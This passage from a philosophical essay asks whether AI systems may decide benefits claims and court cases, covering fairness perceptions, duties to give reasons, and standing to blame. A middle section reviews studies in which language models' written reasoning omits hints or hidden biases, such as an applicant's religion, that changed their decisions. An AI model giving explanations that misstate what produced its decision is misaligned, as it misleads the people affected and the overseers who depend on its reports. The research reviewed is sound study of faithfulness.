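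Two more studies found the gap. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, report that participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but rated decisions by a human and an AI system together much like purely human ones. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 people evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal.

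This is some of the best evidence for the debunking argument. If people wanted a human judge because they valued careful human attention, a cursory review should not have satisfied them. But they might instead value having someone responsible for the decision, which even a cursory review could provide. Human review removed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, so a single figure for "the public's preference" can be misleading.

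The participants in 2020 and 2021 were also judging software that followed flowcharts or made statistical predictions, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how people would rate a language model that could question John and write an opinion.

### Preferences that count whatever their cause

The public's preference for human decision-makers may be evidence that human decisions are valuable, but it could also count as a democratic input. A town may keep an inconvenient old courthouse because residents love it, and nobody has to prove that their affection reflects some deeper value. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, call people's subjective evaluations of fairness "normatively relevant", partly because perceived fairness affects whether people comply with the law. The 2022 court study also treats the fairness gap as one reason to employ human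 judges, though not necessarily a decisive one.

The debunking argument doesn't refute this reply, since the residents' affection for the courthouse would count even if habit fully explained it. But a survey doesn't have the authority of a vote, and the people who express the preference may not be the ones harmed by it. If most voters like the idea of human benefits officers but never claim disability payments, a minority suffers the extra wrong refusals so that the majority can feel comfortable.

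The preference for a human decision-maker deserves more weight when it belongs to the claimant herself, because she is the one harmed if the decision is wrong. That supports letting her choose a human officer, but not forcing one on everyone. Some claimants would choose the machine. Huq points out that appearing before a powerful stranger who examines your flaws can be humiliating, and that an impersonal decision may protect dignity better.

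### The comparison with racial preferences

A critic can object that some preferences should count for nothing, however many people share them. Suppose most litigants in a town prefer judges of their own race or sex, even after seeing that other judges are equally accurate. A court should not assign judges on that basis, even if litigants would then see it as fairer and comply more often.

The comparison with racial prejudice has some psychological support. Bigman and Gray found that people's aversion to machines came partly from a perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and they note that people have denied full moral status to other races because of perceived differences in mind. But people were wrong to think that other races had lesser minds, whereas they may be right that a parole computer feels nothing. Even then, it remains an open question whether its lack of feeling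 matters to its rulings.

Excluding Black judges wrongs the judges and signals to every Black citizen that the court considers them less fit to hold office, whereas declining to use a piece of software ordinarily does neither. In both cases, though, popularity alone can't justify a preference, and a preference based on a false belief about competence loses much of its claim to be accommodated. A large part of the fairness gap may well rest on such a belief.

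### Getting used to machines

Coglianese expects calls for humans to make decisions to fade. He cites eBay's automated dispute tool as an early sign, since customers who have used it are apparently more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. If he is right, today's preference for human decision-makers may look like a passing discomfort with new technology.

But a preference can fade even when there was a good reason for it. People who move to a busy road stop noticing the traffic, although the noise may still be harming their sleep. Stone and Mittelstadt have a similar worry about automated systems in everyday use. If everyone accepted AI judges in 2040, they might have lost a prejudice, or they might have stopped paying attention.

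### How to tell bias from value

Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing two similar groups of people, one that has long dealt with a well-run automated benefits office and one that has long dealt with a badly run one. If the preference for humans fades equally in both groups, habit is the likely cause. If it fades only in the group with the well-run office, people are responding to how the system treats them.

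Experiments on judges should also check what participants believe, not just what they have read. Participants could watch a human and a machine decide many cases with known answers, then estimate each one's error rate. If the fairness gap disappears among those who think the two are equally accurate and thorough, mistaken beliefs about performance probably caused it. If it remains, researchers could test whether a particular value explains it by varying the features that should matter to people who hold that value. For example, people who want somebody to be responsible for a decision should care whether the human reviewer is named and can face consequences for a bad ruling.

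The most useful study would let real claimants choose whether a human or a machine decides their own appeals, while varying the machine's accuracy advantage from zero to 20 percentage points. The advantage at which a claimant switches to the machine would give an estimate of V for someone directly affected by errors. If most claimants switched at 1 point, their preference for humans would be real but far too weak to justify keeping the invented agency's officers, whose error rate is 4 points higher than the machine's.

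## Why people are owed reasons and a hearing

Suppose an agency stops a claimant's disability payments without giving reasons or asking for her side first. Even if the decision is correct, and she would have lost whoever made it, most people would still think the agency had treated her badly. Her complaint would hold even if humans and machines decided equally accurately, and it doesn't depend on whether she likes dealing with humans.

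It is less clear what the agency should have given her, or whether it owed the explanation to her at all. Accounts differ on whether the powerful owe explanations mainly to the public or to the people whose lives they affect.

### Lazar's publicity argument

Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defends the first account. His argument has three steps:

1. People who govern others need procedural legitimacy and proper authority.
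2. They can have neither unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether they have them. This is the publicity requirement.
3. Members of the community can find that out only if those in power are able to explain how they decide.

He uses "proper authority" to mean the right to hold power, which is close to what "legitimacy" has meant so far, and "procedural legitimacy" to mean using power within its proper limits.

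The first step rests on a view of power as one-way control, where A can shape B's prospects and B cannot do the same to A. B is then at risk of wrongful interference and stands below A, and a society in which A controls everyone else does not govern itself. Good results can outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks something regrettable remains even then. To answer the objections, A must keep within set limits, follow public rules consistently, be open to challenge, and hold the power because the governed granted it democratically. Someone who thinks that competence alone can give a right to decide will reject this step. But they still need some way to tell which authorities are competent, which gives them a separate reason to want explanations.

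For the second step, Lazar points out that people can't hold officials to their rules without knowing whether the officials followed them. He adds that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations, so a claimant who can't tell whether officials treat her as an equal does not really have equal standing. He also compares authorising a government to giving consent. Consent is doubtful when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they can't withdraw a permission they don't know they gave.

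Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. He concludes that the town has not given her any authority over you. But one could also say that she has the authority and that you are blameless for ignoring it, since you couldn't have known. Either way, a badge would solve the problem without explaining why she chose you. The example therefore supports a duty to prove authorisation much better than a duty to explain particular decisions.

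Australia's Robodebt system illustrates the third step. It sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits, based on spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Lazar reports that the authorities had no right to apply this rule, as a class action later showed. The rule was simple enough for anyone to understand, so the problem was that the public didn't know the government was using it. Human clerks who applied the same rule in secret would have wronged people in the same way.

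### How much explanation the public needs

Lazar asks that the powerful be able to show which rules and evidence they use, whether they treat like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who authorised whom. He does not ask for the mathematics of a neural network or a written explanation of every decision. If publishing the details would help people cheat, officials can share them privately with the public's representatives.

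One objection is that accuracy matters more than giving reasons. A patient would take a drug that works for unknown reasons over a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have grounds to trust, and a shared interest in the patient's recovery. A benefits agency could use random checks in place of trials, but it would find it harder to claim a shared interest with applicants, because it saves money whenever it refuses someone.

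Another objection is that human officials are opaque too, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar doubts that people are quite so irrational, but his main reply is that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what its officials were thinking. Officials can show what procedure they followed and what evidence and rationale they relied on. He adds that algorithmic systems could in principle meet the same demands. His reply answers the objection, but it also implies that human officials have no special advantage over algorithms in explaining decisions.

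He does worry about a community that relies on models nobody understands. He compares it to a person who follows a horoscope in everything and happens to do well. She is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right. This is a good reason for the public to understand how its government decides, but the public would understand just as little if human officials kept their reasons secret.

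Lazar thinks the claimant with the unexplained letter may have no valid complaint of her own if the agency was right to stop her payments, although the rest of the community has one. That seems to miss part of what went wrong, since she is the one who has to live without the money and doesn't know why.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts with the person affected by a decision. She recalls Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Her real-world example is the teachers whom Washington, D.C., fired partly on the output of a proprietary evaluation model that nobody could explain to them. She says these people lack informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and challenge decisions that misapply them.

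Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a protection counts as a right only if it guards an important interest against a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks a right to explanations passes this test in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. The right therefore applies to some private companies as well as governments, and to paper bureaucracies as well as computers.

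Few people can use evidence that comes without an explanation, though institutions might prefer to release it that way. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know the rule an institution uses and the main reasons why the institution thinks it appropriate.

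Explaining each decision in detail to the person affected could be very expensive, and simple explanations might be useless. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use them. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. With Robodebt, by contrast, people needed only to learn the general method to correct mistakes in their own cases. Vredenburgh allows that some of the experts could be AI systems, mainly where an institution distributes benefits and less depends on any one decision.

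She is stricter about high-stakes decisions that impose harm or settle what people are entitled to. For these decisions, she says, the right prohibits opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to meet the rules. If disability payments are an entitlement, the invented agency could not use an opaque neural network to stop them, even if the network were more accurate than its officers.

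Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), reply that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what matters than some alternative. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare to support a right.

How often claimants can use reasons to correct a mistake is partly an empirical question. Suppose that 600 of the AI system's 800 yearly errors are wrongful refusals, and that a good statement of reasons lets one in three of those claimants find and prove the mistake. That would add 200 correct decisions, half as many as the agency gains by replacing its officers with the system. If only one in 50 could do it, giving reasons would correct 12 decisions, and the agency might do better to spend the money on audits. Even then, the agency controls its own audits,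 and a right to reasons lets claimants look for mistakes without waiting for one.

Some explanations can also give an institution more power over people. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Pamuk criticises counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. If a child-protection system told parents to move house or stop drinking to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system by standards the public sets politically. One of her cases is the US State Department, which began using AI in March 2025 to look for support for terrorist groups in foreign students' social media posts. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first six weeks without showing students the evidence. Telling students which phrases to avoid might have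 saved some visas, but it would not have helped anyone ask whether the policy was justified.

### Reasons about this person

The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that a just institution must be able to show ordinary people that it is just. For officials and courts, this idea supports two conditions on the reasons for a decision. The reasons must be determinate for the individual case, connecting the law to the facts about the person affected, and they must be accessible to that person and to others with a stake in the decision.

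A decision can meet one condition and fail the other. If an agency applies a secret rule to a claimant's own medical records, its reasons are determinate but inaccessible to her. If it publishes every weight in a statistical predictor, its reasons are accessible, but they are about people who resemble her. Police can fine a motorist because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports cars often speed, even if they publish the figures that show this.

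This is a serious objection to using predictors to settle what someone did or is owed, but it applies to a kind of reason that humans use too. A parole board that refuses to release a man because people with his record usually reoffend is also judging him by what others did. Any forecast of behaviour relies on such comparisons to some extent, so a strict version of the condition would rule out much of what human judges do at bail hearings.

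Huq questions whether governments have a general duty to give reasons. Trial judges overrule objections without explanation, the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without saying why, and legislatures pass laws without agreeing on what every clause means. These practices show that the duty cannot cover every official act, but it may still cover decisions that take away someone's income or freedom. When a machine makes such decisions, Huq argues, there are still reasons behind them, which people supplied when they chose its data and its goal. Those choices may explain why an agency adopted a test, but they don't explain why a particular claimant failed it.

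### Being heard when it changes nothing

The simplest argument for a hearing is that the person affected may know something the decision-maker doesn't. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that if there were a right to human review, people the system had correctly refused would also use it, and reviewers would wrongly approve some of them. The people who appeal may also be the better-off or better-informed, rather than those with the strongest cases. He would rather correct the data for everyone.

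Others think that taking part matters even when it doesn't affect the result. They say that people need to explain and justify themselves, and that denying them the chance insults their dignity. Huq tests this claim against US law. The best evidence for it is the Sixth Amendment, which lets criminal defendants represent themselves even when this doesn't help their case. But defendants usually exercise their rights under the amendment by choosing a lawyer, so he thinks it protects the choice of an agent rather than personal involvement. Those who do represent themselves must follow formal rules that keep them at a distance from the judge. He also rejects an appeal to mercy, since nobody has a right to it.

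This evidence is weaker than Huq suggests. Someone who sends a lawyer to argue her case has still taken part. Legislatures can change everyone's rights without hearing anyone individually, but US law often requires a hearing when officials, such as those at a benefits agency, act against particular people based on facts about them. That rule can't prove that the law values participation for its own sake either, because hearings also prevent mistakes. Huq treats legal practice as only a rough guide to morality. He admits that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who bases the law's claim to a citizen's allegiance on her taking part as a morally responsible equal.

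Suppose an officer at the agency seals his decision in an envelope and then invites the claimant to speak for an hour. She would be right to feel mocked, because speaking has little value if nothing she says could make a difference. If the officer instead listens with an open mind and still rules against her, the outcome is the same, but she has much less to complain about. She is owed a decision-maker who would rule differently if she gave a good enough reason.

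An AI system could meet that condition. The agency could test this by running the same case again with a new medical report and checking whether the ruling changes when it should. It can't run this test on an officer, who will remember the first version. Some people would add that the claimant needs someone who can sympathise with her, but that claim needs its own argument.

### Legitimate, though nobody can tell

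A more radical objection is to the publicity requirement itself. Brinkmann (2023) argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that legitimacy is not transparent. He calls a value transparent if anyone of average mental ability could feasibly find out whether something has it.

His direct argument is that extreme injustice makes a government illegitimate and is sometimes hidden from ordinary people, so illegitimacy can be hidden too. Many past societies rested on slavery or class hierarchy, and some of their members could not see that this was wrong. His indirect argument is that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise the existing order. If a government could be illegitimate only when its subjects could tell, critics could not use the idea against a regime that had deceived its subjects thoroughly enough.

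The direct argument is about bad governments that look legitimate. Lazar makes the converse claim, that no government is legitimate unless people can tell that it is, and both could be true. But Brinkmann still raises a problem for Lazar, because to be sure that a government is legitimate, people would have to rule out every hidden injustice, and they can't. Lazar can answer that publicity concerns only how officials use their power and who gave it to them, not whether their aims are just.

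That answer doesn't cover everything. Brinkmann describes a working-class student of colour whose college tutors subtly treat him worse than his classmates. He drops out, and everyone, including him, decides that he lacked talent. Nobody notices that the tutors have failed to treat like cases alike, which is one of Lazar's own procedural standards. Lazar could fall back on his view that legitimacy comes in degrees. Brinkmann objects to a similar retreat, from requiring transparency to seeking as much of it as possible, because it turns a strict requirement into a goal to balance against others.

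Retreating to this weaker view makes little difference for a benefits agency. An agency can have a duty to give reasons without losing its right to decide every time it breaks that duty, just as a court that publishes a judgment late is still a court. Brinkmann's opening example fits this view. A government conscripts a man named Anthony to fight in a just war but keeps the justification secret. Brinkmann thinks a government can have authority that its subjects are unable to recognise, but still calls it "morally troubling" to force Anthony to fight. Secrecy may be justified in wartime, but a benefits agency will rarely have such a good excuse. An institution can't guarantee that people will notice every injustice, but it can tell them what it knows about its own decisions.

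If Brinkmann is right, an opaque AI decision-maker might be legitimate even though nobody could tell that it was. That would weaken the publicity objection to machines.

### What the agency must do

The agency owes the public an account of its rules, the evidence it accepts, its test results, and the chain of authorisation from the legislature down to whatever makes the decisions. It owes the claimant the rule it applied, its findings about her, the evidence for them, and an explanation clear enough for her or a free adviser to use. It must also give her a chance to reply while her reply can still change the result, and a way to appeal.

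An officer who writes only "failure to cooperate" breaks this duty. Suppose an AI system instead writes that the limit is 50 metres and that, according to a medical report from March, the claimant can walk 80. She can check the report and may discover that it belongs to another patient. The system has served her better than the officer, provided that the grounds it gave actually produced its decision. Neither Lazar's argument nor Vredenburgh's requires a human to give those reasons.

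Lazar's argument does require humans at the start of the chain, because the power to decide has to come from the political community. That supports the authorisation claim. The need for an appeal supports a version of the review claim, but it doesn't settle who should hear the appeal, even though appeals are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. A second copy of the same system would be a poor check, but so would a human reviewer who gives no reasons and rarely looks beyond the first decision.

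## Whether a machine's explanation can count as its reasons

The agency's AI system can write a clear letter that states the rule, the evidence and the conclusion. Whether the letter gives a claimant the reasons for the decision depends on what an explanation is supposed to be. It could be a causal account of what produced the decision, or a justification, which gives grounds that would support the decision whether or not they influenced it. It could also be an avowal, a statement by someone who decided on those grounds and stands by them, so that others can question her about them and hold her to them.

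Cox separates causal accounts of a decision from justifications for it, and argues that people who demand explanations usually want the grounds that justify a decision to be the ones that produced it. A faithful explanation is one that reports what actually produced the decision.

Suppose the agency applies the 50-metre walking test to a claimant whose medical report puts her limit at "about 60 metres, with pain after 30". The system refuses her claim and cites the 60-metre limit in its letter. The agency then corrects the grammar in her personal statement, changes nothing else, and runs the case again. This time the system approves the claim and cites the pain after 30 metres. The grammar correction changed the decision, but neither letter gives grammar as a reason.

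The refusal letter is a respectable justification, since the 60 metres does support refusing her. It is misleading as a causal account because it leaves out her grammar, which tipped the decision. She could spend months getting a better medical report and lose again for the same reason. The letter is also not an avowal, because nobody at the agency formed a view of her case. An officer who disliked bad grammar could send the same misleading letter, but at least there would be someone to question about it.

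### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge could get every case right and still decide on the wrong kind of basis. He imagines two judges. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. A "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Each orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, as the human judge would have.

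If Tom asks why he should pay, the Martian can only tell him about particles, and the monster can only tell him about patterns of letters. Neither is the kind of answer that could justify taking his money. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI judge built on data is in the same position, because it predicts what people would regard as the correct ruling. Since he grants the machine perfect accuracy, his objection still applies in the equal-accuracy comparison.

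He sets a low standard for human judges, and even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets it, because a rule is at least an attempt at justification. He doesn't assume that machines lack consciousness or understanding. He would let the monster replace an economist who forecasts markets, since a forecast needs no moral or legal basis.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees. If a machine writes opinions as persuasive as a judge's, he sees little reason to prefer the judge for most legal questions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an argument composed to support a result is not the basis of that result. He adds that in many cases no answer is right before the ruling, so a ruling is right partly because it was reached on the basis of reasons. This is a good reply for hard cases, but it has much less force when an officer has misread a medical report, because then there is a right answer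 and the process failed to reach it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is harder to defend when language models reason in text before they answer. Such a model might write that the limit is 50 metres, that the claimant can walk 60, and that she therefore fails the test. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks these advances change nothing, because statistical prediction still produces the words. But a similar objection applies to people, since the firing of neurons doesn't justify anything either. He answers that human reasons exist at the level of conscious thought. A defender of AI judges can likewise answer that the model's reasons exist at the level of the text it writes, not the statistics that produce it.

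Ebrahimi Afrouzi tries to resist this argument by treating the statistics as the machine's highest level, with only electrical circuits below. This is plausible for a tool that turns a file into a score, but less so for a model that writes down a rule and then uses it to reach its answer, because the rule is then part of the basis for the decision, which is enough by his own standard. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that imitating the steps of human reasoning is itself reasoning because it can produce new information.

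This reply works only if the model's answer depends on what it wrote. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says we can be certain that the apparent rationale had nothing to do with the actual basis of the decision. Researchers have tested whether this is true of language models.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. If the final answer was then wrong, it had probably depended on the written reasoning. Gemma-2-9B, a small and fairly old model, gave wrong final answers in 3.9% of trials on easy maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks.

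On the easy maths problems, the model nearly always ignored the planted error and reached the right answer without comment. So Ebrahimi Afrouzi's description fits easy problems fairly well but is wrong for a large share of harder ones. The figures may also understate how much the text matters, because a model that corrects the planted error in writing is clearly using the text but still reaches the right answer. Jia and Mu could not determine how often this happened, because the count changed enormously with the instructions they gave the AI model that classified the results.

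*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research. Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but a model can also keep writing long after its answer is fixed. This is awkward for a benefits agency, because most appeals are probably routine, and routine cases may be the ones where the written reasoning has little effect on the answer.

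### What the reasoning leaves out

Even reasoning that drives a model's answer may omit something important. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

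*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did, so developers may be able to improve faithfulness. *CRoS* (2026), for instance, presents a training method that improves both accuracy and faithfulness.

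A cruder keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The second figure should worry a claimant more, because an agency would normally send her the final letter and not the working notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 more models, including some very large recent ones. When an answer followed a user's preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if documents such as emails only implied the preference than if someone had stated it outright. This matters to a claimant because her file is full of such documents.

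*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to the benefits letter. The researchers had seven models screen job candidates, loan applications and university applicants, using pairs of files that differed in a single feature. They then looked for features that changed the models' decisions but were rarely cited. In 2,500 loan applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion shifted Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, in favour of minority religions. When the sentence reversed a decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one file and as outweighed by good credit in the other, although the figures were identical.

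Most of the hidden effects found in hiring were of similar size, between about 3 and 5 points, and the models tested are no longer the latest. Misleading letters make the invented agency's mistakes harder to correct, because the claimant doesn't know what to challenge. They don't add to the number of mistakes, since the system's 800 a year already include any wrong refusals that a hidden factor causes.

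Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into the hint tests. Any explanation leaves things out, so a model that omits a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced the written reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

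They also found that asking again can get a model to mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time. Repeated attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

One omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But a claimant especially needs to know whether something improper tipped the decision, and she can't learn that from an explanation that leaves it out. Barez and colleagues take a sensible middle position by requiring an explanation to disclose all the critical causes, but not to describe every computation.

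Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is an unreliable way to find bias in its decisions. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was mostly below 0.6. An agency would do better to follow Arcuschin and colleagues by changing one detail at a time in thousands of old files and checking which changes alter the result.

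### People invent reasons too

A model's explanation, given afterwards, of how it reached an answer can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found a mixture of calculation and memorised shortcuts inside the model, but its explanation described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

People also sometimes misstate the reasons for their choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked 120 people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly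 handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

The people in the experiments made quick choices about unimportant things. A judge who spends a week on an opinion may know her reasons much better than they did, and she may change her mind while writing. But the multiple-choice questions with planted hints used to test the models aren't much like judging either. Neither set of experiments measures how often written legal reasons are unfaithful, so they can't show whether judges or machines give more faithful ones.

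Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges also lack genuine reasons, this undermines human courts without supporting AI ones. But a society needs one or the other, and a fault they share equally is no reason to choose the human one. He is more troubled by juries, which give no reasons at all and whose members may vote on different grounds. One possible answer he offers is that juries decide only questions of fact, but he accepts that this would let AI systems serve as jurors.

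Critics may also be applying a double standard to machines and people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi himself warns that holding machines to standards we don't apply to humans, without a good reason, could block valuable automation. There are at least two reasons to be stricter with machines. A single system's mistakes can cluster, and people have a fair idea of what sways other people, such as tiredness or prejudice. Few would have thought to check a hiring model for a hidden preference for candidates who speak Spanish, one of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

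An agency can, however, test a machine by rerunning its cases, so it has less need to rely on the machine's own account. The fairest rule seems to be that neither humans nor machines may decide on improper grounds, and that both must show that they comply in whatever way is available to them. Since machines can go through far more demanding tests than officers can, an agency can fairly require those tests. But it would be applying a double standard if it accepted letters from untested officers and rejected a system that had passed its tests because the system's letters might be incomplete.

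### The judge who flips a coin

Cox argues that the demand for faithful explanations gives no advantage even to a conscientious judge who knows his own thinking. In Cox's example, a woman sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction and hacks it so that it turns and hits a cyclist instead. The cyclist sues. He clearly wins under one theory of what judges should do, because nobody may use another person merely as a means of saving others. The woman clearly wins under a rival theory, because established doctrine makes public necessity a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally plausible and a mistake equally serious either way, so he flips a coin, which Cox considers rational, and the result favours the woman.

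The judge can't admit in his opinion that the coin settled the case without defeating his own purpose. Both theories hold that the case has a clear answer, so a ruling that cited the coin would be wrong under either. He therefore writes that public necessity is a complete defence and doesn't mention the coin.

Perfect ties are rare, but Cox thinks the same problem arises when a judge leans one way, or breaks the tie by asking which side would be harmed less by losing. Easy cases have part of the problem too, because when every plausible theory gives the same result, readers can't tell from the opinion which theory the judge follows, or how she would rule if the theories gave different results.

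The argument shows that the best human opinions can be unfaithful, but not that they are as unfaithful as a machine's might be. The judge took the stated ground seriously, and would presumably have ruled the other way if convinced that the defence had an exception. The coin also favours no group, whereas a hidden preference for good grammar repeatedly harms some claimants. And many disability appeals depend on a simple question, such as how far someone can walk. An honest officer who reads the medical report and applies the limit can explain her decision faithfully, because she has no doubt about legal theory to conceal. Cox's argument is strongest in hard cases, where many people most want a human judge. There, it isn't enough to object that a machine's opinion may not reveal what decided the case, because a good judge's opinion may not reveal it either.

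### Reasons with nobody behind them

Even a perfectly faithful letter from a machine would not be an avowal, and some lawyers, including the law professor Frank Pasquale, think that is the real problem. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), a contribution to an Australian discussion of automated government, Pasquale accepts automation in simple, low-stakes cases, such as a fishing licence or a driver filmed passing a red light. In many other cases, he wants human officials to work out their reasons in response to the arguments people put to them. He worries about tools such as one planned in Nevada, which would draft rulings on unemployment appeals for officials to approve.

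He finds support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required a minister to consider submissions about the land, but he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had "to apply his own mind to the issues", and Justice Kiefel held that he must also appreciate who was making the arguments.

The case shows that a person whom Parliament has told to think about something can't leave the thinking to others. But its rule is about delegation by ministers, so it doesn't settle whom Parliament may choose for the job. Pasquale himself suggests that if ministers have too much to read, Parliament could give the task to a larger group of people. The dispute is over whether Parliament could give it to a machine.

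The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão de Oliveira makes a more ambitious claim about courts in a paper on due process, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that giving reasons is part of judicial power itself, not only a safeguard on its use. In his view, a court can bind the parties only with a justification specific to their case that "a human judge has authored and can defend". He says statistical systems can't supply one because they produce correlations rather than reasons about the case.

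The part about correlations faces the same difficulty as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument, since a language model can apply a rule to the facts of a particular file. The part about authorship is harder to answer, because someone who gives a reason takes on commitments. An officer who refuses a claimant because the claimant can walk 60 metres should also refuse the next claimant who can. The officer has to reconsider if a doctor shows that the figure is wrong, and can be fired for lying about the grounds. A language model can write that it stands by a decision, but if an update next week makes it rule the opposite way on the same facts, nobody will be bound by what it wrote.

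The agency could take on most of these commitments itself. It could declare every letter binding, so that a refusal lapses if its stated ground proves false, and the same ground applies to every similar claimant. It could also promise to reopen a case whenever a test shows that an unstated factor decided the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi suggests a similar step for juries, in which people would treat a verdict as having a collective rationale, much as they treat companies as responsible agents.

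De Oliveira could object that an agency which adopts thousands of letters nobody has read has not authored any of them. That is true, but it is unclear how much a claimant loses if the agency keeps its commitments. A human must decide her case if she is owed a person who has weighed it and will answer for the result. If she is owed grounds that somebody is bound by, the agency needs people with the time and power to answer challenges and reverse decisions, but a person doesn't have to make every initial decision.

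## Whether only humans have the standing to blame and punish

A criminal court that convicts a man tells him that he has done wrong, whereas a benefits agency that refuses a claim tells the claimant that she doesn't meet a test. Suppose an AI system finds that Daniel burgled his neighbour's house, tells him that he betrayed her trust, and sends him to prison for two years. A human judge would have reached the same verdict, imposed the same sentence and used much the same words. If Daniel still has a complaint, it may be that a machine lacks the standing to condemn him.

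Philosophers use "standing" to mean a person's or body's entitlement to blame, judge or punish someone. People can lack it even when the blame is deserved. For example, a colleague who never answers emails on time has little standing to scold you for a late reply.

### The usual conditions

The philosopher Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, lists four conditions that others have proposed:

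- Non-hypocrisy: the blame must not be hypocritical.
- Non-involvement: the blamer must not have had a part in the wrong.
- Warrant: the blamer must have good grounds for thinking the person blameworthy.
- Business: the wrong must be some of the blamer's business.

G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006), an essay about who may condemn terrorists, discusses how hypocrisy and involvement can undermine a critic's standing. A critic who has done something similar or worse can be told "Look who's talking," and one who shares responsibility for the very act can be told "You're involved in it yourself." Cohen's example of involvement is a Nazi officer who orders a subordinate, on pain of death, to commit a crime. Outsiders can condemn the subordinate for obeying, but the officer can't.

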